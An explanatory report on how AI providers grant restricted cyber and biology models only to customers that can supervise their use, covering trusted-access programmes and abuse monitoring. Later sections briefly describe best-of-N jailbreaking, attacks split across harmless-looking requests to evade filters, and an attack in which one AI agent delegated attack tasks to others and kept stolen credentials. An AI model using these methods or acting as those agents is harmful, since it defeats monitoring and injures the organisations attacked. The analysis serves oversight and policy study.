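# Making AI access depend on the customer's capacity for oversight

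## What it means to make AI access depend on the customer's oversight

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers supply their most capable or least restricted models only to organisations that show they can supervise how the models are used. An applicant may have to name an accountable person, vet its staff, secure its systems and set up a procedure for reporting misuse. A capacity condition is a requirement of this kind, about what the customer is able to do. The provider is the company that develops the model and grants access to it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the model or builds a service on it. A trusted-access programme gives approved applicants models or functions that others cannot get. Drug regulators and export authorities have longer experience with comparable conditions. It is still unclear whether AI providers can enforce capacity conditions and whether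 the conditions reduce harm.

### The chain from provider to the people affected

A hospital group might want a language model to read referral letters and propose the order in which specialists should see patients. It may never deal with the model's provider directly, because it can rent the model through a cloud platform, a company that runs software for others on its own computers. Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* (2021) announced an early example of this arrangement, in which customers could use the models of OpenAI, later the developer of ChatGPT, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, at first by invitation only. The group's engineers build the referral tool on top of the rented model, and nurses and booking clerks are the end users. Patients, most of whom will never see the tool, bear the consequences if it puts an urgent case at the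 bottom of the list.

Suppose the group's security staff also want a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so they can test the hospital's own network. This model could affect many more people, because other hospitals run the same software, and a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen password could use the model to attack them.

Each party in the chain has different information. The provider knows the model and, if it stores the traffic, the text that goes in and out. The platform knows which account pays. Only the hospital group knows who was at the keyboard, what job that person does and what happened to the answer.

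The chain can also grow longer without the provider's knowledge if a customer resells access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November 2026, require anyone who operates a service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models to get the company's review and approval first. An application that only uses a model to power its own features is exempt. The referral tool would therefore be exempt, but a hospital group that passed direct model access on to independent clinics would need approval.

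### Who the applicant is, what it will do, what it can supervise

*Structured access* (2022), an early account of controlled release, describes controls that developers can build into an AI system, its interface, and the rules on who may use it and for what purposes. Under capacity conditions, access also depends on whether the customer is able to oversee the system.

An identity check can establish that the hospital group exists and that the person signing works there, but a genuine hospital may have nobody watching how its staff use the model. A use restriction limits what the model may be used for, but a rule in a contract doesn't prevent misuse by itself. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports that providers had no technical safeguards for some of the uses their terms covered. A capacity condition concerns supervision inside the deployer: whether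 trained staff check the rankings, whether a named clinician is responsible for them, and whether an administrator can cut off a user the same day.

OpenAI's current policy combines all of these when a customer asks for an exception to its rules. OpenAI decides case by case, weighing "the partner, proposed use, applicable safeguards, and the partner's compliance commitments". The first factor concerns identity, the second use, and the last two capacity. The policy does not specify what level of safeguards would be enough or how OpenAI tests them.

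Any of the three can take the form of a hurdle before access or a duty that continues afterwards. For the referral tool, the difference might look like this:

| Kind of condition | Before access, the hospital group must | After access, it must |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | prove its legal identity and who may sign for it | confirm its details again when the provider asks |
| Use restriction | declare that the tool will sort referrals | keep the tool to that purpose |
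| Capacity condition | name a responsible clinician and show that trained staff will check the rankings | keep those staff in post, answer alerts, cut off abusers and report misuse |

The timing of a check matters most for conditions on a customer's capacity. A company's legal identity seldom changes, but a hospital with two trained reviewers in March may have none by September. Often the provider's only evidence is an attestation, a statement signed by the applicant that a control is in place, which covers only the day it was signed.

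### How providers watch after access

Most monitoring of AI use begins with a classifier, an automated filter that detects or blocks certain requests and answers. In 2022 OpenAI was already using its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. A classifier can raise a flag, an automated alert that some activity may be misuse. Somebody then has to find out whether it is, because when the hospital's security tester asks the model to break into a server, the request may be word for word what a criminal would type. OpenAI lists manual analysis and content review alongside its classifiers in its contribution to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a reporting scheme for AI developers.

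That review requires a record of the exchange. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. A hospital group has good reason to want this, since its prompts contain patients' records. But the provider's staff then cannot read the exchange that triggered a flag, so either the deployer investigates or no one does. Providers may therefore treat a change to monitoring as a separate privilege. For example, Microsoft requires customers to apply for "modified abuse monitoring" of the OpenAI models on its cloud.

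### Why a provider would ask about supervision

Even a provider that stores everything sees only text, while the deployer can ask the employee who used the model about it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledges that reliably classifying individual outputs is difficult and that measuring their social impact across the whole service is even harder.

Securities law has a principle for dividing duties in such a situation. In *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers*, Gerner-Beuerle (2009) argues that the law should hold parties close to the source of the information, who can investigate cheaply, to a high standard of care, and expect less from those for whom checking is expensive. By that reasoning, much of the supervision belongs with the deployer. But Gerner-Beuerle also warns against making a company's executive directors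 solely responsible for its public statements, because they know the most about those statements and also gain the most from false ones. The hospital group is in a similar position as a deployer, since it knows better than anyone whether its staff skip the checks and saves money when they do. Under a capacity condition, the best-informed party supervises itself, so the arrangement depends heavily on whether the provider can verify the result.

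The remaining reason is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. If the security model leaks and criminals use it against other hospitals, the group that let it leak doesn't bear those hospitals' losses. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that a user's interest and society's may diverge. Patients and neighbouring hospitals have no contract with the provider through which they could demand better supervision. The provider can demand it from the deployer, either through its own contract or by requiring the platform to have one.

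### Kraakman's conditions for a private gatekeeper

Lawyers call a party in the provider's position a gatekeeper. In the standard account, *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they neither commit nor mainly profit from but might be able to prevent. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without a right to work. Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability was likely to succeed under four conditions: (1) the misconduct is serious and workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it; (2) the gatekeeper has too little private incentive to prevent it; (3) the gatekeeper can and will reliably stop it, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has; and (4) legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

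The condition about penalties fits some kinds of AI misuse better than others. An anonymous attacker in another country has little to fear from the courts, so the case for having the AI supplier block the attack is strong. A hospital group that uses AI carelessly to sort patients is a known organisation with a licence and an address. Regulators and injured patients can pursue it directly, so the argument for a private gatekeeper is weaker.

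A provider has incentives both to enforce access conditions and to relax them. It earns money from the customers it would have to refuse, a conflict that *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists among the well-known flaws of gatekeeping by banks, auditors and law firms. A scandal would damage its reputation, but Gerner-Beuerle argues that reputation disciplines gatekeepers only in a competitive market where buyers can tell careful firms from careless ones, and outsiders can see very little of how an AI provider screens applicants. Legislation supplies part of the missing incentive. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act places its most specific duties against misuse on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including a duty to secure the model against theft. This duty matters for access conditions because anyone who copies a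 model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without meeting any of the contract's conditions.

The provider looks strongest on the power to prevent, because it can refuse an application or switch off an account. But Kraakman requires prevention to work regardless of the wrongdoer's alternatives, and a refused applicant may find another provider or download a model that anyone can run. A refusal therefore protects outsiders only to the extent that the withheld model is better for the harmful purpose than what the applicant can get elsewhere.

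The cost of checking depends on what the provider tries to detect. Software can scan text cheaply, but finding out whether a hospital's reviewers exist and do their work takes interviews, documents or visits. This is harder when a cloud platform sits between the provider and the hospital. Gerner-Beuerle would spare banks that merely resell securities from a full duty to investigate, because they deal with the lead bank and have no easy access to the company issuing the securities. A provider that reaches the hospital group only through a platform has similarly little access to it. Tuch adds that several gatekeepers on one transaction can leave gaps between them. Here the platform and the provider might each assume that the other had vetted the hospital group.

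Kraakman wrote about legal liability, whereas most conditions on AI access rest on contracts and providers' own policies. His conditions can show whether a provider is well placed to act, but give less assurance that it will. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes a stronger arrangement from other industries, in which regulators expect firms to write inspection rights into contracts with business partners and to pressure or punish violators. Van Loo cautions that such a system, if badly designed, creates a large area of unaccountable private authority. *Out of Context* (2023), a study of AI that companies rent out as a service, raises the same worry and questions whether providers should decide who gets access at all.

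### Two early attempts

OpenAI asked a version of the capacity question in 2020. That June it opened a private test of an interface that let other companies' software send text to GPT-3, its language model at the time, and receive text back. OpenAI had to review each application before it could go live. It explained in September 2020 that its reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the proposed use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, who the end users would be, and how the applicant planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI also ended access for applications whose guardrails were too weak to limit misuse by end users. It considered an application safer if a human stayed in the loop, if the deployer restricted who could log in, or if somebody actively monitored its use.

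The check was light. OpenAI promised on the request form to answer, typically within two business days, with an approval, further questions or sometimes a refusal. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer asked how much technical detail to supply, and someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that a high-level summary should be fine. From a quick read of such a summary, a reviewer can tell whether an applicant has a plan for handling misuse, but can hardly tell whether anyone will carry it out.

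OpenAI then dismantled the process in stages. On 18 November 2021 it ended the waiting list for access, citing better safeguards, but still reviewed developers' applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021). From 25 October 2022 developers could launch without waiting for approval once they had submitted a form with a description of about two sentences and a short screen recording. They still had to follow the policies and send OpenAI an identifier for each end user. On 9 November 2022 the company dropped registration. It said it believed that automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and with less friction, according to an explanation that a developer copied into the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The entry in the policy's changelog gives no figures on misuse before and after the change.

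Some evidence supported that belief. By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many in ways its staff had not expected to be common. The company had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had capped the length of answers to hinder disinformation, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. Reviewers who question applicants only about the misuse they themselves foresee will miss a good deal, and monitoring can correct their expectations. This lesson applies less well to rare and catastrophic misuse, where waiting for the first incident is a poor way to learn. Monitoring also requires that the provider can read the traffic.

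Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, published in June 2022, introduced a policy called Limited Access. New customers had to apply before they could use facial recognition on Azure, and existing customers would lose access unless they were approved by 30 June 2023. Software that only detects a face in a picture stayed open to everyone. Microsoft withdrew general access to functions that purported to infer emotion, gender or age, partly because they could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services.

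Limited Access relies almost entirely on who the customer is and how they will use the service. Applicants must be "managed" customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team, and Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. They may use the service only for the use case they choose from a list. Microsoft can periodically ask them to reverify their information, and it bars use by or for US police departments outright. Its published eligibility rules do not require an applicant to employ reviewers or name an accountable person. Its guidance on human review of mistaken matches is only advisory. Under Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?*, deployers that process biometric data have a continuing duty to notify the people concerned, but this duty is more about disclosure than supervision. The limits on access were still in force in May 2026.

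In 2026, providers resumed vetting organisations before granting access, this time for models with advanced abilities in cybersecurity and biology. The conditions included supervision by the applicant itself. Providers changed the terms several times that year, so any description of a requirement needs a date.

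## What organisations must show to get restricted cyber and biology models

Two programmes from 2026 have the most detailed published conditions. OpenAI supplies GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug research, to institutions it has vetted. Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs a Cyber Verification Program for people who test and defend computer systems. Both companies loosen some of a model's safeguards for approved applicants so that they interfere with legitimate work less often. OpenAI asks its biology customers mostly about governance, while Anthropic asks its cyber customers mostly about security controls, credentials and past work.

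### GPT-Rosalind: governance in place of a filter

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training its flagship model, GPT-5.5, further on life-science data. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026), OpenAI's published account of the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, explains that the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and relies on trusted access as the "primary safeguard". OpenAI's more widely distributed flagship models run with automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer in real time, but the company did not deploy these monitors on GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

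Suppose a scientist at an approved institute asks the model why a virus culture keeps failing. If the request shows that the scientist wants a weapon, the model should refuse, because OpenAI still trains it to turn down malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make one. Otherwise, the model answers and no filter blocks it. A classifier may flag the exchange afterwards, and OpenAI can then ask the institute for information, narrow its access or revoke it, but the scientist already has the answer. The remaining protection depends on whether the institute gave the right person an account, and whether anyone there would notice if that person's questions strayed from the approved project.

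The customer's governance therefore partly replaces the blocking classifier used elsewhere. A good argument for this is that a biosafety officer can look up the project, visit the laboratory and talk to the scientist. OpenAI notes that advanced life-science work is inherently dual-use and that some legitimate research may need review in context. The weakness is that a misconduct procedure runs only when somebody starts it, unlike a classifier, which runs on every request, however well or badly it works.

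OpenAI published scores from ten evaluations of the model's capabilities, but no measurement of how well the access conditions work. The card has no figures on how many applicants lacked adequate governance, or on how often a customer's own controls caught misuse. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged that the safeguards plan sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

The scores help show what the conditions protect. OpenAI rated the model's biological and chemical capability as High, which is below the top level, Critical, but still calls for strong safeguards under the company's internal rules. On several risk tests, the specialised model did no better than GPT-5.5. It scored 51.2% on troubleshooting virology experiments, against 53.7% for GPT-5.5, and 36.4% against 37.3% on finding errors in commonly published laboratory protocols. It did clearly better on unpublished protocols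 that depend on hands-on experience, with 53.3% against 44.1%. Apart from that practical skill, approved users mainly gain answers to advanced questions that GPT-5.5 would refuse, which is why good supervision matters.

### What OpenAI asks of a biology customer

OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for the GPT-Rosalind research preview, lists three criteria under governance and safety oversight. The June 2026 system card covers them more briefly. Of the programmes described here, this one sets the clearest conditions on a customer's capacity for oversight, though OpenAI lets applicants decide much of what those conditions involve.

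The applicant must have clear processes for compliance and for reporting misconduct. For example, a laboratory technician who sees a colleague using the model for something odd should be able to tell someone who has the power to act. Without a real-time filter, such a report may be the first warning. OpenAI does not specify on the form whether the institution must pass these reports to OpenAI, or how quickly.

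The applicant also needs controls against insider risk, the danger that someone with a legitimate account misuses it. Passwords and hardware keys are little help because the insider has them. An institution might separate the person who approves a project from the person who runs it, or have a second scientist read a sample of the exchanges. OpenAI doesn't prescribe these measures, but in the system card it requires customers to apply insider-risk controls to their authorised users and give those users appropriate onboarding.

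The form's remaining governance criterion is that the institution has designated an individual accountable for safety and oversight. This gives OpenAI someone to contact and makes it harder for the institution to treat a failure as nobody's job. But OpenAI sets no required seniority, qualification or minimum time for the role. The form's main contact is the person who submits it, who need not be the accountable individual.

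OpenAI also asks institutions to control access. They must give accounts only to people with a defined, approved need, limit each person to the access their task requires (least privilege), and withdraw access promptly. For example, if a postdoctoral researcher moves from a protein-design project to a teaching post, the institution has to notice and remove the account. In the system card, OpenAI makes this a continuing duty. It also seeks to monitor for customers that fail to maintain the required controls, and for material changes in who uses the model and for what.

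Applicants report most of this to OpenAI themselves. The person submitting the form certifies that it is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge "after due inquiry and reasonable diligence". They then go through a government ID check and provide basic business details. OpenAI also runs business verification and compliance screening on applicants outside government, which it says is meant to confirm that they are authentic and to keep out fraudulent or unsuitable ones. These checks can detect a fake institute, but they would not show whether the accountable person at a real one has ever opened the usage logs.

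By November 2026 OpenAI had split the programme into two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation approved for Discovery needs a further review to move up to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, so the customers it trusts more get both stronger models and lighter monitoring. The quality of the review for Research is therefore especially important, but OpenAI's guidance does not say what additional governance an organisation must show to pass it.

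The November guidance also changes who is responsible for access. In a company or institute, a member with authority to represent the organisation applies, and a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms before OpenAI activates the model. In a laboratory at a US university without an OpenAI enterprise agreement, the principal investigator or a designated lab lead applies and controls who has access. The person supervising the use may then also be the person whose research benefits most from it. Gerner-Beuerle described the same conflict among company directors. OpenAI limits the effect by approving a particular laboratory or workspace rather than the whole university.

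### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic vetted exceptions for some time before it published detailed requirements. In 2025 it manually reviewed users who wanted models without its output-restricting classifiers. It considered whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how it handled information security. In 2026 Anthropic ran two cyber schemes. Project Glasswing gave its Claude Mythos models to organisations that secure the most critical software. The Cyber Verification Program offered a single level of reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models.

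On 6 October 2026 the company replaced these with three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work to limit what malicious users can do, but that defenders also need the strongest tools. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds developing working exploits and penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for authorised, high-risk tests on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks.

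The table lists the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of 2 December 2026. An API key is a password that software sends with its requests to the model. Phishing-resistant login uses something that a fake website cannot trick the user into giving away, such as a hardware key.

| Requirement | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
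| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls the applicant attests to | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; organisation-controlled devices; outbound network controls | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
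| Background checks | Not listed | Attestation | Attestation |
| Named team lead and approximate headcount | Not listed | In-house and government teams | Not listed, though the application names the team |
| Staff certifications | Not listed | At least two certified testers for a small firm without stronger proof; one of three options for in-house and government teams | Not listed |
| Advance authorisation of tests | Not listed | In-house and government teams confirm it for every test | Applicant shows that it may test systems of this kind |
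| New rules from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant login; no static or long-lived API keys | None announced | None announced |

The December rules close a gap between the tiers. Anyone who has a stolen API key can use it, so replacing keys weekly only shortens the time a thief can use one. Anthropic recommends that customers move to Workload Identity Federation, under which a program proves its identity and receives short-lived credentials. In Anthropic's developer console, the two upper tiers already work only when API keys are switched off, yet applicants still attest to replacing keys every seven days.

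Most of the table is about security. These controls reduce the risk that an outsider takes over an account and help tie each request to a person. Requirements for supervising that person begin with Red Team Access, and the most demanding version applies to a company's own red team, the employees who attack its systems as a real intruder would. Anthropic asks for the team's name, lead and approximate headcount, and for confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This approval comes closest to supervision because a second person has to agree before a test begins. However, the applicant confirms it only as a general practice, and Anthropic does not list individual approvals among the evidence to submit.

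An in-house team must also prove that its organisation has a security programme. It can use the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in their sector. A SOC 2 Type II report is more informative than the annual report section because it contains an auditor's findings on whether controls worked over a period, while the company writes the annual report section itself. None of this evidence is specifically about how the company supervises an AI model.

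The caps of 75 and 25 users also help with supervision, since one team lead can keep track of 25 people far more easily than 500. The customer may add only members of the team named in the application, and everyone it adds must meet the tier's security requirements.

Specialized Access is the most permissive tier, and Anthropic reviews every new applicant for it in depth together with the US government. Applicants must describe which activities they cannot carry out under Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. In the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic told existing Glasswing members, the organisations with the longest access, that they would move into this tier without a new approval for current models.

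Under the October version, Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that somebody diverts the model's capabilities, and the risk that a third party compels access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant with excellent internal supervision could fail on any of these grounds, because they concern outside pressure.

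Cyber approval has no effect on Anthropic's biology safeguards, which stay in force in every tier. A company that wants fewer restrictions on biological research has to go through the separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Google and Microsoft as sales channels

Many customers use Claude through a cloud platform, so the platform and Anthropic could each rely on the other's vetting. In this programme, Anthropic decides who gets access. Customers using Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry link their cloud account in Anthropic's verification portal and apply there. Google's platform for AI agents also requires its customers to accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. These steps help Anthropic monitor use, but they don't show that the customer monitors it too.

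Customers who buy OpenAI's cyber models through Amazon's Bedrock service likewise still need OpenAI's approval. Microsoft's Limited Access policy for facial recognition, described earlier, is an older example of a platform vetting customers itself, based on their identity and declared use.

### Identity and purpose in OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI asks less about governance in cybersecurity than in biology. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered approved applicants GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for defensive work. A smaller group could get GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for authorised attacks on test systems, subject to stronger verification and account-level controls. OpenAI said it might ask an organisation about its cybersecurity capabilities, its intended work, the account it would use and whatever else it needed to establish trust. It weighed identity, risk, intended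 use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor is about how much good the applicant could do with the model, so a well-known security company might score highly on it without any internal review.

Daybreak began in June 2026 as OpenAI's wider security project, with Trusted Access as its system for approving users. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI added two access tiers in August. By November the company was calling the approval programme Daybreak Access. With Daybreak Blue, some general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work. Daybreak Red, which only organisations can now request, adds specialised cyber models and covers penetration testing and exploit development.

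The application still depends on who the customer is and what it wants to do. In its enterprise form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it reduces misuse by requiring "additional identification and professional use-case information". It says these measures work together with its existing cyber safeguards, and it does not expect them to prevent all misuse. If OpenAI asks for business verification, the verification company Persona carries it out, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. Persona also handles verification for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, so confirming an identity is evidently standard enough for both providers to outsource it.

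OpenAI's other requirements concern account security. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, and they must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the account-security requirements or lose access. Organisations using Daybreak Red must enforce single sign-on, so that employees log in through one system the employer controls. By default, software can connect to the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, only from internet addresses the customer has registered.

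OpenAI introduces a requirement about human supervision after it approves a customer. In the version current in December 2026, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells customers to name the person who will run their first workflow and the person who will review it, which the application does not ask. Customers should also keep that workflow narrow and keep humans involved in high-impact findings and repairs. This is sensible advice, but the instruction to name a reviewer applies to the first workflow, and OpenAI does not describe how it would learn that the reviewer had stopped reviewing.

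OpenAI's two programmes may differ because they retain different technical safeguards. OpenAI describes its cyber checks as one layer among several, whereas for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 it made trusted access the main layer and left out real-time blocking. A provider that removes more of its own controls has more reason to ask about the customer's controls. Anthropic's tiers only partly fit this pattern. Security requirements rise from Defense to Specialized Access, but the questions about team leads and authorisation depend on the type of organisation applying as well as on the tier.

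### A small testing firm applies for Red Team Access

A hypothetical nine-person firm, in business for three years, tests the networks of regional hospitals. Two of its testers hold the OSCP, an offensive security certification, but the firm itself has no accreditation. Under the terms of 2 December 2026, an administrator of the firm's Claude account applies on its behalf and describes what the team does and how it will use the model. The firm then needs the following.

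| What the firm produces | What it shows | Bearing on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name, address and registration number; the applicant's photo ID | Identity | None |
| Business registration at least one year old | The firm is not a shell created for the application | None |
| Public information about its testing services | Line of business and reputation | None |
| At least two testers with offensive certifications | Technical skill | Indirect: one tester could judge the other's work |
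| One document from the past year, with confidential details removed: a client's reference, a test report or a statement of work | Recent genuine work | Possible: a statement of work may show who approved a test and where its limits lay |
| Attestation of phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company accounts and controlled devices | Account and device security | Indirect: a reviewer can tell who did what |
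| Attestation of outbound network controls | Limits on where the firm's machines can connect | Some: the firm can contain a mistake |
| Attestation of background checks | Staff vetting | Some, but it covers past conduct |

The firm could pass on every row without anyone there reading what a tester asked the model to do. Its strongest evidence concerns skill, but a skilled tester whom nobody monitors could do the most damage with an exploit-writing model. Background checks reduce that risk by screening out people with known problems in their past, but they can't identify an employee who will run into debt a year later or try an exploit out of curiosity on a system outside the contract.

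Anthropic asks for less evidence from cybersecurity firms that have one recognised credential in their own name, and keeps a separate list of requirements for them. The credential can be a testing accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams. It can also be a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. If the nine-person firm had such a credit, it could offer that instead of the certificates, the client document and the other items on the small-firm list, although it would still have to attest to the security controls. The credit would show that someone at the firm had found a flaw, but not that an outside body had examined the firm's procedures, as an accreditation may.

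Anthropic's guidance also requires less evidence from outside testing firms than from in-house teams about how they organise their work. A bank's own red team must name its lead and confirm that every test has advance approval. The evidence lists for outside firms include neither item, even though these firms attack systems that belong to other people. Red Team Access restricts the firms to authorised testing, but they do not have to show that they have a procedure for obtaining permission.

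A second application covers some of the missing questions. Approval for a tier covers only security work on the firm's own systems, so the nine testers cannot yet use the model for a hospital. To offer a managed service, the firm must apply separately and explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. The firm's own staff must review the finished work before the hospital gets it, and the hospital may not prompt the model or see its raw output. The firm must also supply a security contact and the name and title of a company officer who signs off. In October 2026 Anthropic also required applicants to confirm six security commitments.

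This second stage covers supervision more fully than anything in the Red Team application. It requires a person to check the model's work before it reaches the client, and a named officer to sign for the arrangement. The check protects the hospital against a poor report, but less so against a tester who misuses the model during the work, because the misuse may not appear in the report. In a firm of nine people, the officer who signs may also be one of the two certified testers.

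### Reviewer hours, response times and drills

The application guidance for these programmes sets specific numbers for many requirements, but not for supervision. API keys last seven days, a red team has at most 75 users, a small firm must be a year old and employ two certified testers, and a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws must have run for 12 months. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks applicants how many hours a week someone spends reviewing use of the model, or how many users each reviewer covers. Neither sets a deadline for answering an alert or cutting off a suspect account. OpenAI asks GPT-Rosalind customers only for "timely" revocation.

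Part of the reason is probably that a provider's software can observe security settings directly. Anthropic's console can keep a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements, but it can't show whether a team lead has read last week's logs. Hours are also a crude measure, since a reviewer can spend them badly, and a fixed quota would burden a nine-person firm more than a bank. Response times are easier to define and harder to fake. A provider could send a harmless test alert late on a Friday, ask the customer to identify the user and suspend the account, and record how long it took. Neither company lists such a drill among its conditions, although a provider would learn more about the nine-person firm's supervision from one than from the firm's certificates.

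## Who reviews misuse alerts when the data stays with the customer

People learn little from a test alert unless someone at the customer can look up what the user did, which requires a record of the exchange. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that their strongest models needed monitoring across many requests, but some of their customers could not let an outside company hold the data. Both companies now offer arrangements that leave the data with the customer and move much of the work of investigating alerts to the customer's staff.

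### Misuse spread over many requests

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack whose individual steps look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools can detect an intruder. A network administrator might ask either question, but the two together could be preparation for a break-in.

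Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder method, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. The company says that espionage and data extortion campaigns, too, become visible only across many requests.

Stolen passwords and keys are a harder case because the thief's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that each request looks ordinary on its own, so the provider has to notice a change in the account's behaviour. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human input, add to the problem. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation that Anthropic had documented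 in September. It targeted roughly 50 organisations, and one agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Zero data retention in its older form makes it difficult to connect related requests. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results for these customers, so it can see that an account has raised several flags, but it cannot go back and review requests that seemed harmless when they arrived. OpenAI's version of modified abuse monitoring, an option Microsoft also offers on Azure, has a similar weakness because it excludes customer content from the abuse monitoring logs, except for image and file inputs in rare cases.

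It is less clear how long a provider needs to keep the data. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without showing that 30 days is the right number. The company does not disclose how much past traffic its newer system analyses at once, so outsiders can't estimate how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid detection.

### From the June rule to the November beta

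On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began storing all prompts and outputs of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. The storage requirement applied on every platform, including rented clouds. Customers with zero data retention had to turn on storage for the part of their account that used these models, or stay with older models.

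Anthropic could enforce this rule with software. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, its system rejects a request to Fable 5 if the customer's retention settings do not meet the requirement. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks both models on its Bedrock service unless the customer turns on data sharing with the provider. Few conditions on access are as easy to enforce, since a computer can check the setting on every request.

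Anthropic withdrew the models on 12 June and kept the 30-day requirement when it restored Fable 5 on 1 July. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) warned professionals in those fields to consider what the policy meant before processing another sensitive document.

Anthropic says regulated firms generally accepted the security argument but had trouble complying. Before letting another company hold sensitive data, a bank may have to notify all its customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

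On 19 August OpenAI announced a different approach, called Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The approach looks for patterns across related exchanges without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. Early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

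Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. More than 100 customers had contributed to the design, along with a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic dropped its 30-day data retention requirement only for some customers. The requirement remains the default, and on 9 November the company applied it to two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the September announcement as a retreat after pushback from enterprises.

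Both alternatives had reached customers by December, though neither was open to all of them. OpenAI began a phased rollout of its version to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was in public beta by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). It worked on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic checks each organisation's eligibility, and its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, does not guarantee access.

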